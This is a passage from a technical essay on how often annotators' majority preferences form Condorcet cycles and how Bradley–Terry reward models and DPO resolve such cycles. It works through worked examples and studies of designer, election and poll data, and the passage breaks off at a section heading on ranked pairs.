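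| Everyone has a complete, strict ranking | They judge separate pairs and often see no difference | More, up to 25 percent if every choice is a coin flip | Strong for the mathematics, weak for the frequency of ties |
| Answers express real preferences | They sometimes give unstable answers or respond to wording | More if answers are random, fewer if everyone follows the same cue | Moderate for instability, weak for its effect on comparisons |
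| Responses are distinct | They often compare similar responses | Fewer if the same people judge every pair, more if different people do | Strong for similarity, indirect for cycles |

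## Cycle rates measured in real preferences

Some of the departures from impartial culture (IC) raise the cycle rate and others lower it, so theory alone can't determine how often annotators' majority preferences form a cycle. No published study appears to have counted majority cycles where several annotators judged text responses to the same prompt. The closest measurement covers preferences over AI-generated images, and the largest covers preferences over political parties.

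### Designers ranking AI-generated graphics

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of posters, logos, social media posts and similar graphics, judged by ten professional designers in two panels of five. Four text-to-image models each produced one image per prompt. Each designer compared all six pairs of images on a single criterion, such as typography or colour harmony. Each of the nine criteria had its own set of 80 prompts.

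The researchers turned each designer's six pairwise choices into a strict ranking, then checked whether the panel's majority preferences among the four images contained a cycle. When five people rank four images at random, a cycle occurs 21.1 percent of the time, which is the right baseline here because the same designers judged every pair.

Zhu and colleagues report that no individual designer's choices were circular in 3,600 sets of comparisons, even though the designers agreed little with one another. The procedure may have contributed to this consistency, since designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled.

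The table also gives Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two people order the same way minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and 0 on average for random ones.

| Preferences | Average τ | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference, aesthetics panel | 0.159 | 15.0% |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 12.5% |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 8.7% |
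| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 13.8% |
| Typographic craft | 0.119 | 7.5% |
| Overall preference, descriptions panel | 0.163 | 15.0% |
| Colour accuracy | 0.144 | 11.3% |
| Spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 15.0% |
| Accuracy of the text in the image | 0.224 | 6.2% |
| *Sushi* | 0.144 | 10.7% |
| *MovieLens* | 0.216 | 14.6% |
| *HPSv2* | 0.302 | 6.0% |
| *Random rankings* | 0 | 21.1% |

All nine rates are below the baseline. Visual hierarchy, colour accuracy and the two typography criteria are significantly below it at the 5 percent level, but only the two typography criteria pass the stricter 0.56 percent threshold that corrects for running nine tests. The pooled result is much stronger. Across all criteria, 84 of 720 prompts, or 11.7 percent, had a cycle, which is about six standard deviations below the roughly 152 that random rankings would produce.

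These rates are per prompt, so they look high next to the per-triple rates in earlier sections. Four images form four triples, and if there is any cycle, one or two of those triples are cyclic. The TASTE average therefore means that between 2.9 and 5.8 percent of triples are cyclic, compared with 6.9 percent for five random rankings.

Zhu and colleagues drew many small panels of five people and four options from each of the three reference datasets. Sushi contains rankings of ten kinds of sushi by about 5,000 people, and MovieLens contains film ratings. In HPSv2, which is closer to AI training, ten annotators ranked images from nine generators for each of 400 prompts. The researchers kept the four best generators, whose similar average ranks made the comparisons fairly close, but the cycle rate was still only 6.0 percent.

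A dataset with more agreement can still have more cycles. MovieLens has a higher average τ than Sushi, but also more cycles. One possible reason is that viewers gave films one to five stars, so many of the four-film rankings must have involved breaking ties.

### Whether low cycle rates rule out factions

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the low cycle rates rule out factions of designers with incompatible tastes. They assume that factions push the cycle rate above the random baseline. Three factions with rotated rankings do, but two factions with opposite rankings never produce a cycle in an odd-sized panel.

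The agreement figures rule out some of these cases. The average τ is positive on all nine criteria, whereas it would be zero if half of all designers held one ranking and half held its reverse. But opposed factions of unequal size can produce a positive τ, as the table below shows for three options and randomly drawn panels of five.

| Population | Average τ | Cycle per triple |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks at random | 0 | 6.9% |
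| 40% share a ranking, 60% rank at random | 0.16 | 4.3% |
| 50% share a ranking, 10% hold its reverse, 40% rank at random | 0.16 | 2.7% |
| 60% share a ranking, 20% hold its reverse, 20% rank at random | 0.16 | 1.0% |
| Three equal factions with rotated rankings | 0.11 | 37% |

At the same average agreement, populations with a larger opposed faction have fewer cycles, because opposite rankings cancel out and there is less random noise. If we extend these populations to four images, the one with no opposed faction would have a cycle on 8.5 to 17 percent of prompts, and the one with a 10 percent opposed faction would have a cycle on 5 to 11 percent. Cycle rates for the nine TASTE criteria range from 6 to 15 percent, so each population is compatible with some of them.

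The results are therefore good evidence against large rotated factions, which the average τ alone could not exclude, but weak evidence against a minority with opposite tastes. Each panel had one designer who stood apart. The pair of designers who agreed least included this person on all five aesthetic criteria and on three of the four description criteria. Zhu and colleagues treat these two designers as individual outliers, but we would also expect a panel of five to include only one member of a faction that makes up a fifth of the profession.

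Opposed factions of unequal size seem to occur. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, analysed human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. A mixture of three rankings described the choices. The largest, with 59 percent of the weight, places children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second, with 26 percent, roughly reverses this order and favours doctors and executives. If 59 percent of people held one ranking, it would decide every majority in a large group, so there would be no cycles despite a deep moral disagreement.

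Zhu and colleagues conclude from their result that designers don't form factions, so they recommend one reward model for all designers over a mixture of several. A low cycle rate doesn't support that recommendation, since a mixture could still serve a minority with opposite tastes.

### 253 national elections

*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) reports the largest count of cycles in human groups. It uses post-election surveys from 59 countries, covering 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections between 1996 and 2021, with an average of about 1,730 respondents per election. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. The researchers converted each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as ties and placing unrated parties last.

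Five of 8,099 triples, or 0.06 percent, formed cycles. Under impartial culture, about 710 would have. Even the lower rate of 5.6 percent that Tsetlin and colleagues cite for random rankings with ties would have produced about 450. Four of the cycles were below a Condorcet winner. Only the 2011 Peruvian presidential election had no Condorcet winner.

Barbaro and Kurella then used a bootstrap to check how much the results depended on who happened to be in each survey. For each election, they drew 10,000 new samples, each the same size as the original, from the survey's respondents with replacement, and repeated the analysis on each one. Every resample had a Condorcet winner in 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections and 34 of the 41 presidential ones.

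The Peruvian survey showed a cycle, but almost 74 percent of the resamples for that election had none. When the researchers weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters, none of the 10,000 resamples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 percent of them. For Croatia's 2007 election, however, weighting raised the share of resamples with a cycle to 11.4 percent. Weights were available for only some of the elections.

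In a second check, Barbaro and Kurella accounted for imprecise ratings by adding a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to each one. This breaks ties and can reverse a preference of one or two points. They repeated this 10,000 times per election, and cycles appeared in more than 5 percent of repetitions in only four elections. In Iceland's 2003 election, where many respondents had rated parties equally, cycles appeared in about 11 percent of repetitions in the bootstrap but 2 percent with the added noise.

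### Why close contests didn't produce cycles

Many of the elections were close, but a close contest usually puts the winner in doubt without creating a cycle. In Germany in 2013, 799 respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats and 772 preferred the reverse. The Social Democrats became the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of the resamples. Every resample was still transitive, because both parties were well ahead of the Greens.

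The closest three-way contest was in the Netherlands in 2017. Among 938 respondents, the conservative VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368, and the centrist D66 led the VVD by 342 to 327. Reversing both results would create a cycle if D66 still led GroenLinks. Resampling reverses the first lead nearly 40 percent of the time and the second more than a quarter of the time. If the two reversals were independent, both would happen in about one resample in ten.

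The two results are far from independent. Only 50 respondents ranked GroenLinks above the VVD and the VVD above D66, the only ranking that pushes both results toward the cycle. Most people who preferred GroenLinks to the VVD did not also prefer the VVD to D66. A resample with more people who preferred GroenLinks to the VVD therefore tends to strengthen D66's lead over the VVD while weakening the VVD's lead over GroenLinks.

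Barbaro and Kurella attribute the absence of cycles to ideology. Voters tend to like a party less the further it is from them on a left-right scale, so few rank the middle party last. In the Dutch case, about 80 percent of rankings were single-peaked, and fewer than 20 percent of respondents put D66, the middle party of the three, last.

The evidence for ideology is solid, but some of it is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper cites a regression that accounts for 83 percent of the variation in ratings, but that figure includes differences between individuals and between elections. Ideological distance alone accounts for about 51 percent. The paper also says that the effect of ideological distance doesn't vary significantly between elections, although its standard deviation across elections is 1.65, compared with an average effect of 2.32. In a separate analysis, 83 percent of elections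 needed two or three dimensions to describe voters' ratings, yet majorities remained transitive, so a single left-right axis can't be the whole explanation.

### From electorates to small panels

The election result shows that large groups of people with real, structured opinions rarely have circular majorities. Its rate of 0.06 percent is not a good estimate for annotators, mainly because annotation groups are hundreds of times smaller.

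Online polls show how much size can matter. *BallotRank* (2026) covers 22,309 polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked voting. Only 73.6 percent had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.7 percent of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States. Ties probably account for some of the polls without a winner. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, counted cycles in an earlier set of its polls and found them in 17 percent of those with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1 percent of those with at least 100. (The number of options also varies between polls, so size may not be the only cause.)

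A cleaner test is to draw small groups from one large population. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, did this with eight national election surveys from Germany, France and the United States, and with subgroups of French voters. They considered three parties or candidates at a time and drew 10,000 samples of each size. For each sample, they recorded whether the majorities were intransitive and whether the Condorcet winner and the full order matched those of the full survey.

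| Survey | Narrowest lead | Sample size | Intransitive | Right winner | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States 1996 | 14 points | 5 | 3% | 63% | 29% |
| | | 20 | under 1% | 86% | 58% |
| | | 101 | about 0 | over 99% | 92% |
| Germany 1976 | 2 points | 3 | 2% | 46% | 11% |
| | | 500 | about 0 | 66% | 65% |
| | | 2,000 | about 0 | 81% | 81% |
| French Communists 1988 | 35 points | 3 | about 0 | over 99% | 77% |

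Small samples from a real electorate can therefore have a cycle rate of 2 or 3 percent even though the full survey has no cycle. This is many times the rate in the 253 elections, but still lower than random rankings would produce.

More importantly, a sample was far more likely to get the majorities wrong than to produce a cycle. In the German survey, samples of three found the right winner less than half the time, and three incorrect orders were each at least twice as likely as the right one. (The American figures count a tie in the sample as an error, which lowers the success rates for small groups.) A panel of three to five annotators runs the same risk, because its majorities may form a ranking that has no cycle but that most people would disagree with.

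Other differences between voters and annotators are harder to measure. Survey respondents rated parties they had known for years, while an annotator chooses between two unfamiliar texts in a few minutes. Each respondent rated all or most of the parties, but different groups of annotators often label different pairs, which makes cycles more likely. Nobody has shown that one or two dimensions organise preferences between chatbot responses as the left-right scale organises preferences between parties. Caution or length might do so for some prompts, but the relevant dimension could change between prompts.

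### What the text data allow

Several datasets have many annotators per prompt, but most lack the comparisons needed to find a cycle of three. In the human test in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), for example, six annotators judged answers to 20 prompts, with six answers per prompt. The researchers arranged the answers in a circle and paired each with its two neighbours, which covers 6 of the 15 possible pairs. No three answers are all compared with one another, so the only possible cycle runs through all six. Community Alignment can't be used to count cycles either, because its annotators only chose a favourite.

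The most promising source may be *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' responses are. It collected 25 ratings per response for 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, or 18,750 ratings in all. Each prompt's 15 responses form 455 triples, so the dataset has 22,750 triples. If the same people rated all the responses to a prompt, we could turn their ratings into rankings and count the cycles, as Barbaro and Kurella did for parties. If different people rated different responses, we could only compare average ratings, which can never form a cycle.

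Until someone makes such a count, measurements of labelling noise give a rough idea of what to expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated comparisons of text responses after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. If every comparison were equally hard, each answer would match the annotator's underlying preference 80 percent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

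If all annotators shared the same underlying ranking and made independent errors at this rate, 16 percent of triples would still form a cycle with one label per pair, and 5.5 percent would with five. These figures are only illustrations, because real annotators also disagree and some pairs are much easier than others.

### Telling a real cycle from sampling error

A panel's majorities can form a cycle even when the population's do not. To conclude that the population has the same cycle, we need evidence that each of the three majorities exists in the population. One simple test requires each majority to be statistically significant on its own at the 5 percent level. If any of the three is not a majority in the population, the chance of wrongly accepting that particular cycle is at most 5 percent.

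A panel of five annotators with consistent rankings can never pass this test, because only a unanimous vote would be significant at the 5 percent level and the narrowest majority in a cycle can't exceed two thirds. A two-thirds majority first becomes significant at 20 out of 30 people, so confirming even the clearest possible cycle takes at least 30 people who each judge all three pairs.

Narrower majorities need far more labels. If one response leads another by m in the population, where m is 0.1 for a split of 55 to 45, the chance that a sample of n people has the right majority is approximately Φ(m√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the German survey, with a lead of 0.02 and 2,000 respondents, this gives 81 percent, the same figure Regenwetter and colleagues found. The table gives the number of labels per pair needed for a 95 percent chance that the sample has the right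 majority.

| Split in the population | One majority is right | All three majorities are right |
|---|---|---|
| 67 to 33 | 23 | 37 |
| 60 to 40 | 65 | 110 |
| 55 to 45 | 270 | 450 |
| 51 to 49 | 6,800 | 11,300 |

(The last column assumes the same split on all three pairs and allows for the worst case, in which the errors never coincide.)

The bootstrap is useful for large surveys but reveals little about small panels. If three annotators hold the three rotated rankings, only 22 percent of resamples contain all three, so the cycle disappears from the other 78 percent. This would happen even if the population consisted of three equal rotated factions and the cycle were real.

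A small panel can't confirm any single cycle, but many small panels together can show whether cycles are unusually common. The TASTE study used this approach with 80 prompts per criterion. The conclusion depends on the baseline. Random rankings are the right baseline for testing whether people agree more than chance would predict. The baseline should be a population with one shared order and realistic errors when the question is whether there are more cycles than noise would produce.

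Chawla and colleagues describe a test of this second kind. They applied it to the repeated choices of seven language models, but the steps would also work for annotators:

1. Score each option by its average share of wins against all the others, as Borda does.
2. Fit a curve that gives the chance of winning a comparison from the gap between two scores. The curve can have any shape, as long as a larger gap never lowers the chance of winning.
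3. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same number of comparisons per pair as the real one.
4. Compare the real data with the simulations.

Finally, they measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The language models violated this condition more than the simulations did in nearly every case, which shows that noise around one shared order couldn't explain the models' choices.

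Preferences can violate this condition without forming a cycle. If 70 percent prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C and 60 percent prefer A to C, the condition fails, but the majorities still rank A first, B second and C third. Anyone who uses the test on annotators should therefore count majority cycles in both the real and simulated data. Most prompts have too few responses to fit a separate curve for each, so one curve would have to be fitted across prompts.

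Cycle rates must also count the same unit to be comparable. *Beyond Arrow* reports at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects of an AI benchmark, or 89 percent. For each subject, the researchers searched all 20 sets of three performance metrics, and all triples of models within each set, and a single cycle anywhere was enough to count the subject. That share of subjects can't be compared with the 0.06 percent of triples in the election surveys or the 11.7 percent of prompts in TASTE.

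## What a reward model does with a cycle

A reward model gives every response one number, so it can't match all the majorities in a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair ties, some reward matches every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle.

When there is no cycle, we can construct such a reward. If we start at any response and keep moving to one that beats the current one, we never return to an earlier response, so we must end at one that no other response beats. We give that response the highest reward, set it aside and repeat the search among the rest, assigning the next highest reward each time. In every pair, the response that the majority prefers then has the higher reward.

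The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but not that training will find it. Developers choose rewards by minimising the log-loss, which can contradict a majority preference even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, three of the five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other responses, but a Bradley–Terry fit to all the comparisons puts B first.

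### Which majorities the fit overrides

The fitted reward model orders responses as Borda does, by average win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* when developers sample every pair equally often, collect unlimited comparisons and let the model assign any reward to each response. Their proof covers disagreement caused by anything the reward model isn't given as input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed.

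The result follows from the log-loss. At its minimum, a small change to any one reward no longer lowers the loss. For response i, this means

Σ 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))] = Σ p(i over j)

where both sums run over all the other responses j, and p(i over j) is the share of annotators who prefer i to j. The left side is the total win rate that the model predicts for i, and the right side is the actual total. A response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted total, so the rewards must follow the order of the actual totals. (If one response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as its reward grows. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large rewards, which leaves the order unchanged.)

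Suppose annotators rank three responses from best to worst. 30 percent rank them A, B, C, 30 percent B, C, A, 25 percent C, A, B, and 15 percent A, C, B. Then 70 percent prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C and 55 percent prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 45% | 115% | 0.20 |
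| C | 55% | 40% | – | 95% | −0.07 |
| B | 30% | – | 60% | 90% | −0.13 |

The fit ranks the responses A, C, B. This agrees with the majority preference for A over B but contradicts the other two, including the 60 percent who prefer B to C. Any ranking has to contradict at least one majority here, and the ranking A, B, C would have contradicted only the narrowest, for C over A. The fit puts C above B because B loses so heavily to A.

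According to the fitted rewards, 58 percent of annotators prefer A to B, 57 percent prefer A to C and 52 percent prefer C to B. If annotators had exactly those preferences, the majorities would form the ranking A, C, B, with no cycle. The totals would still be 115, 95 and 90 percent, so the fit would return the same rewards. Developers therefore can't tell from the rewards whether the annotators' preferences contained a cycle. To find out, they have to check each pair in the original comparisons.

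Training can turn these small gaps into large differences in how often the model produces each response. If the starting model produces the three responses equally often and β is 10, the trained model produces A 91 percent of the time, even though 55 percent of annotators prefer C to A.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the order

If developers compare only A and C, C gets the higher reward because 55 percent prefer it. When they add B, A moves ahead of C because results against B also count towards the order of A and C. Violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) have a similar cause, although IIA is about changing the annotators' rankings while the set of responses stays the same.

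The number of comparisons per pair matters too. With the same annotators, the order depends on which pair developers leave out:

| Pair that nobody compares | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| None | A, C, B |
| A and C | A, B, C |
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |

Any of the three responses can rank first, even though no one's preferences have changed. When one pair is missing, the other two majorities can't form a cycle, so the fit matches both exactly.

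Developers can also change the order by accident, because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) give an example with three groups of annotators whose preferences are rotations of one another. Overall, 64 percent prefer A to B, 64 percent prefer B to C and 55 percent prefer C to A. The table shows each response's total win rate before and after a copy of C is added to the set.

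| Response | Total with three responses | Total with a copy of C added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 109% | 154% |
| B | 100% | 164% |
| C | 91% | 141% |

The copy gives every response one more opponent. B beats the copy 64 percent of the time, while A beats it only 45 percent of the time, so B overtakes A.

Adding a copy of one response can change which response the reward model ranks first, even without a cycle. If 60 percent prefer A to B, 55 percent prefer A to C and 70 percent prefer B to C, the majorities form the ranking A, B, C. The fitted reward model gives the same ranking, but adding one copy of C moves B to the top.

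Procaccia and colleagues also tested the effect on text. They asked a language model to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward. When they added near-duplicates and trained again, descriptions about art received the highest average reward.

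Their remedy is to weight each response in the loss by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-duplicates then split a weight instead of counting twice, and in the Paris test the rewards barely changed. The weighted fit orders responses by a weighted average win rate, so it still overrides at least one majority in every cycle.

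Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method works when every pair has many comparisons. In practice, a response may appear in only one comparison, so they suggest grouping similar responses first. They don't estimate how often near-duplicates cause trouble in real data.

### Why an IIA violation is not an error

Borda's IIA violation rate of 100 percent in large groups under impartial culture (IC) means only that the order of some pair could change without anyone changing their mind about that pair. It doesn't mean that Borda's order is wrong for the annotators who took part.

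In the same setting, with three responses, Borda agrees with the majority on a given pair about 89 percent of the time, even though its IIA violation rate is 100 percent. Each annotator adds one vote to the majority margin of the response they prefer, and adds either one point to its Borda lead (two thirds of the time) or two points (one third of the time). Under IC, the correlation between the Borda lead and the majority margin is therefore (4/3)/√2, or about 0.94, and the chance that they have opposite signs is arccos(0.94)/π, or about 11 percent. When they do, the majority is small, because every pair is close to an even split.

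The violation rate can be near 100 percent even when the reward model makes no mistakes. Suppose annotators draw their rankings from the Luce model, with A's reward 0.62 above B's and B's 0.62 above C's. With unlimited comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit recovers these rewards exactly and agrees with every majority. But only 65 percent of annotators prefer A to B, which is below the two-thirds needed to rule out Borda reversals, so almost every large profile from this population counts as an IIA violation.

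A violation is still a warning about data collection. It means that the order of two responses depends partly on what annotators think of other responses, and so on which other responses developers include.

### When every label is all or nothing

The fit can also follow the majorities more closely. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers data in which exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. Each win rate is then 0 or 100 percent, so a response's total is its number of wins, and the fit orders responses as Copeland does.

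If one response wins all its comparisons, it gets the highest reward, and if the labels form a full ranking, the fitted rewards follow that ranking. The same holds for data with several annotators per pair if developers replace the annotators' labels with the majority's choice. In the example cycle with majorities of 70, 60 and 55 percent, each response then has one win and one loss, so all three get the same reward.

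Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why RLHF works well despite its theoretical flaws, but they also call the property "largely incidental", because it depends on developers paying for only one label per pair. Their conditions fit real data only in part:

- Many public datasets have just two responses per prompt. The result then holds trivially, since there is only one pair to order.
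- InstructGPT's annotators ranked all the responses they saw, which labels every pair. But if a single annotator supplies the whole ranking, the labels can't form a cycle, and the fit follows one person instead of a majority.
- In Community Alignment, each choice of a favourite settles only three of the six pairs, so the proof doesn't apply.

Even when every pair has a label, the winner among the labels can differ from the population's winner. In the five-annotator example, 60 percent prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C and everyone prefers B to C. If an independently drawn random annotator labels each pair, A wins both its comparisons 36 percent of the time, B wins both its comparisons 40 percent of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24 percent of the time.

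A larger problem is that reward models learn from many prompts together. Suppose A, B and C are three styles of answer that recur across thousands of prompts, and each prompt has one label per pair. Each label records only which answer won, but across all the prompts A beats B in 60 percent of the labels, the same share as in the population. A reward model that gives each style the same reward on every prompt will order the styles by average win rate, as Borda does, and put B first.

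Majority labels solve this only if the panels are large enough. With three annotators per pair, the majority prefers A to B on 64.8 percent of prompts and A to C equally often. A's two win rates then add up to 129.6 percent and B's to 135.2 percent, so B still comes first. With five annotators, A wins each comparison on 68.3 percent of prompts and comes first, with a total of 136.5 percent to B's 131.7 percent.

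### When the reward is a weighted sum of features

Real reward models can't assign arbitrary rewards to responses, because they turn each response into a list of numbers, called features, and compute the reward from those. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, in which the features are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. They ask whether fitting such a reward satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. Majority consistency means that if the majorities form a ranking that some weighted sum can produce, the fit returns that ranking.

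They prove that fitting with any of the usual convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry log-loss, can violate both. Earlier work had shown that majority consistency can fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. The new proof holds even when all pairs are compared equally often.

In a small example of how this happens, 60 percent of annotators value two features equally, while the other 40 percent dislike the first and ignore the second. Responses A, B and C have the features that Ge and colleagues use in their proof, and C′ is a near-duplicate of C.

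| Response | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.51 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.31 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.001, 0.0015) | 0.0005 | 0.001 | −0.00004 |

The majority preferences form the ranking A, B, C′, C, and a reward that weighted both features equally would match it. But the log-loss is lowest when the first feature's weight is about 0.20 and the second's is about 0.11. With these weights, C ranks above C′, although every annotator prefers C′. The features of C and C′ are so similar that their order hardly affects the loss, and the comparisons with A and B determine the weights.

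The reversal is also harmless, because the two rewards differ by only 0.00004. Ge and colleagues show that such failures are possible, but they don't show that they are common or large.

Both conditions can still fail when the reward is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* for polynomials of any fixed degree, and they show that unanimity can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer. Their counterexamples need more responses as the reward becomes more flexible, and the one for polynomials of degree 10 uses 112. For a fixed set of responses, however, a flexible enough reward can give each response any value, and the fit returns to the Borda order, which always respects unanimity.

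They also found that unanimity is restored for weighted sums in an idealised setting where the differences in features between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions evenly may require new comparisons.

Majority consistency fails even then, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If the annotators belong to two groups, each with its own weights, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the larger group completely, whether that group has 51 or 99 percent of the votes. A compromise may be better.

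Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, ask how far a weighted sum falls short of the two conditions on a given dataset. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so it cannot produce the other four possible rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a correction to each response's weighted sum and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies both conditions by a chosen margin. If the margin is small enough, a total of zero means that a weighted sum can meet the conditions without corrections.

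When the majority preferences contain a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break it, but never drops a unanimous preference. It always ranks a Condorcet winner first. Corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a developer must score new responses with the weighted sum alone. A second version penalises the mistakes that the weighted sum makes without the corrections. On a dataset with separate labels from each annotator, this version violated 16 percent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

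### How much a cycle adds to the loss

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives a lower bound on how much cycles worsen the fit. It concerns the excess loss, which is the reward model's average log-loss minus the loss of a model that knows the exact win rate for every pair. The excess loss has two parts:

- The embedding loss comes from features that don't distinguish between responses that annotators do distinguish.
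- The agreement cost comes from win rates that no single set of rewards can match.

A reward model matches a pair's win rate p exactly only if the gap between the two rewards equals the log-odds, log[p/(1−p)]. The cycle sum S of a triple adds up the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. The corresponding reward gaps always add up to zero, so if S isn't zero, the rewards can't match all three win rates. For majorities of 70, 60 and 55 percent, the cycle sum is 0.85 + 0.41 + 0.20, or about 1.45.

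The three misses add up to S in total, so their average square is at least S²/9. This leads to the bound

agreement cost ≥ (1/18) × average of κS² over random triples

where κ is the smallest value of p(1−p) among the triple's three pairs. The paper describes this weight as reducing the influence of cycles with a nearly even pair, but it does the opposite. Since p(1−p) is largest for an even split, κ reduces the influence of cycles with a lopsided pair.

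A second version of the bound refers directly to majority cycles. A δ-Condorcet cycle is one in which every majority is at least 50 percent plus δ. The weighted cycle probability P is the average over random triples of κ if the triple forms such a cycle and 0 if it doesn't. Then

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × P, with ℓ = log[(1+2δ)/(1−2δ)]

where e is the average squared error in the win rates that results from the features merging different responses.

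Both versions of the lower bound can be well below the actual excess loss. In the example with majorities of 70, 60 and 55 percent, the actual excess loss is 0.019 if we draw responses at random with replacement, as the paper does. The cycle sum gives a lower bound of 0.0055, and the weighted cycle probability gives 0.0009.

The theorem also covers only rewards that predict, for every pair, a split no more lopsided than the one in the data. The paper calls this condition mild, but an ordinary fit breaks it in this example, although the bounds happen to hold anyway. The fitted rewards imply that 57 percent prefer A to C, when in fact 55 percent prefer C to A.

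The guaranteed loss is small for realistic cycle rates. If 10 percent of triples formed cycles with majorities of 60 percent, the second bound would be about 0.002, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing by coin flip.

The paper also argues that richer features can make a reward model worse by revealing cycles that coarser features hide. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. If the features can't distinguish A from C, the cycle doesn't show up and the agreement cost is zero. Finer features reveal the cycle, so the agreement cost rises, but the embedding loss falls by the same amount. In both cases, the best reward scores all three responses equally.

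In tests on two datasets of human ratings and rankings and one of chatbot comparisons, the total excess loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Cycles alone can't explain why the loss rose with more features. As long as new features keep all the old distinctions, a reward model can reproduce any reward it could compute before, so the lowest achievable loss never rises. The extra loss must have another cause, such as limited data or the fitting procedure.

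A high excess loss isn't evidence of a majority cycle either. In the earlier example without a cycle, majorities of 70, 70 and 60 percent prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The cycle sum is 1.29, almost as large as in the example with a cycle. No set of rewards can reproduce these win rates, but the fit ranks the responses A, B, C, which matches every majority.

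## Aggregation rules that do not hide cycles

Pairwise majority has the lowest joint violation rate in the published tables, but developers can't simply adopt it because when it fails, it returns a cycle, which gives a reward model no ranking to learn. Ranked pairs has a much higher violation rate but always returns an order.

The cycle from the previous section is a good test for aggregation rules. In it, 70 percent of annotators prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C and 55 percent prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses A, C, B, which overrides two of the three majorities.

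Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it still gives each response an implicit reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* extends its lower bound on the loss caused by cycles to cover DPO.

### Dropping the weakest majority

Ranked pairs locks in A over B, the largest majority, and then B over C. Adding C over A would create a cycle, so the rule skips that pair and returns A, B, C. The only majority it overrides is the 55 percent who prefer C to A. Adding a copy of C doesn't change the order of A and B, but it can change which response a Bradley–Terry fit puts first.

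If developers turn this order into rewards by relabeling every pair to match it, A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so the fitted rewards rank them A, B, C. But the largest reward gap is then between A and C, the one pair on which most annotators disagree with the order. Leaving that pair out doesn't help much, because rewards that match the 70 percent who prefer A to B and the 60 percent who prefer B to C imply that 78 percent prefer A to C, when only 45 percent do.

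*Differential Voting* (2026) describes training losses whose optimum directly follows a chosen voting rule, provided the reward model can represent the rule's ranking. Even then, the rewards can't show that a majority prefers C to A. To keep that information, a developer has to save the list of skipped pairs.

*Voting with the Graph* instead uses the number of cycles a comparison belongs to as a sign that the AI judge got it wrong. With only three responses, this can't identify the error, because all three comparisons belong to the same cycle. The approach suits cycles caused by noise, but it would also erase a real disagreement.

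### Ranked pairs in OpenAssistant

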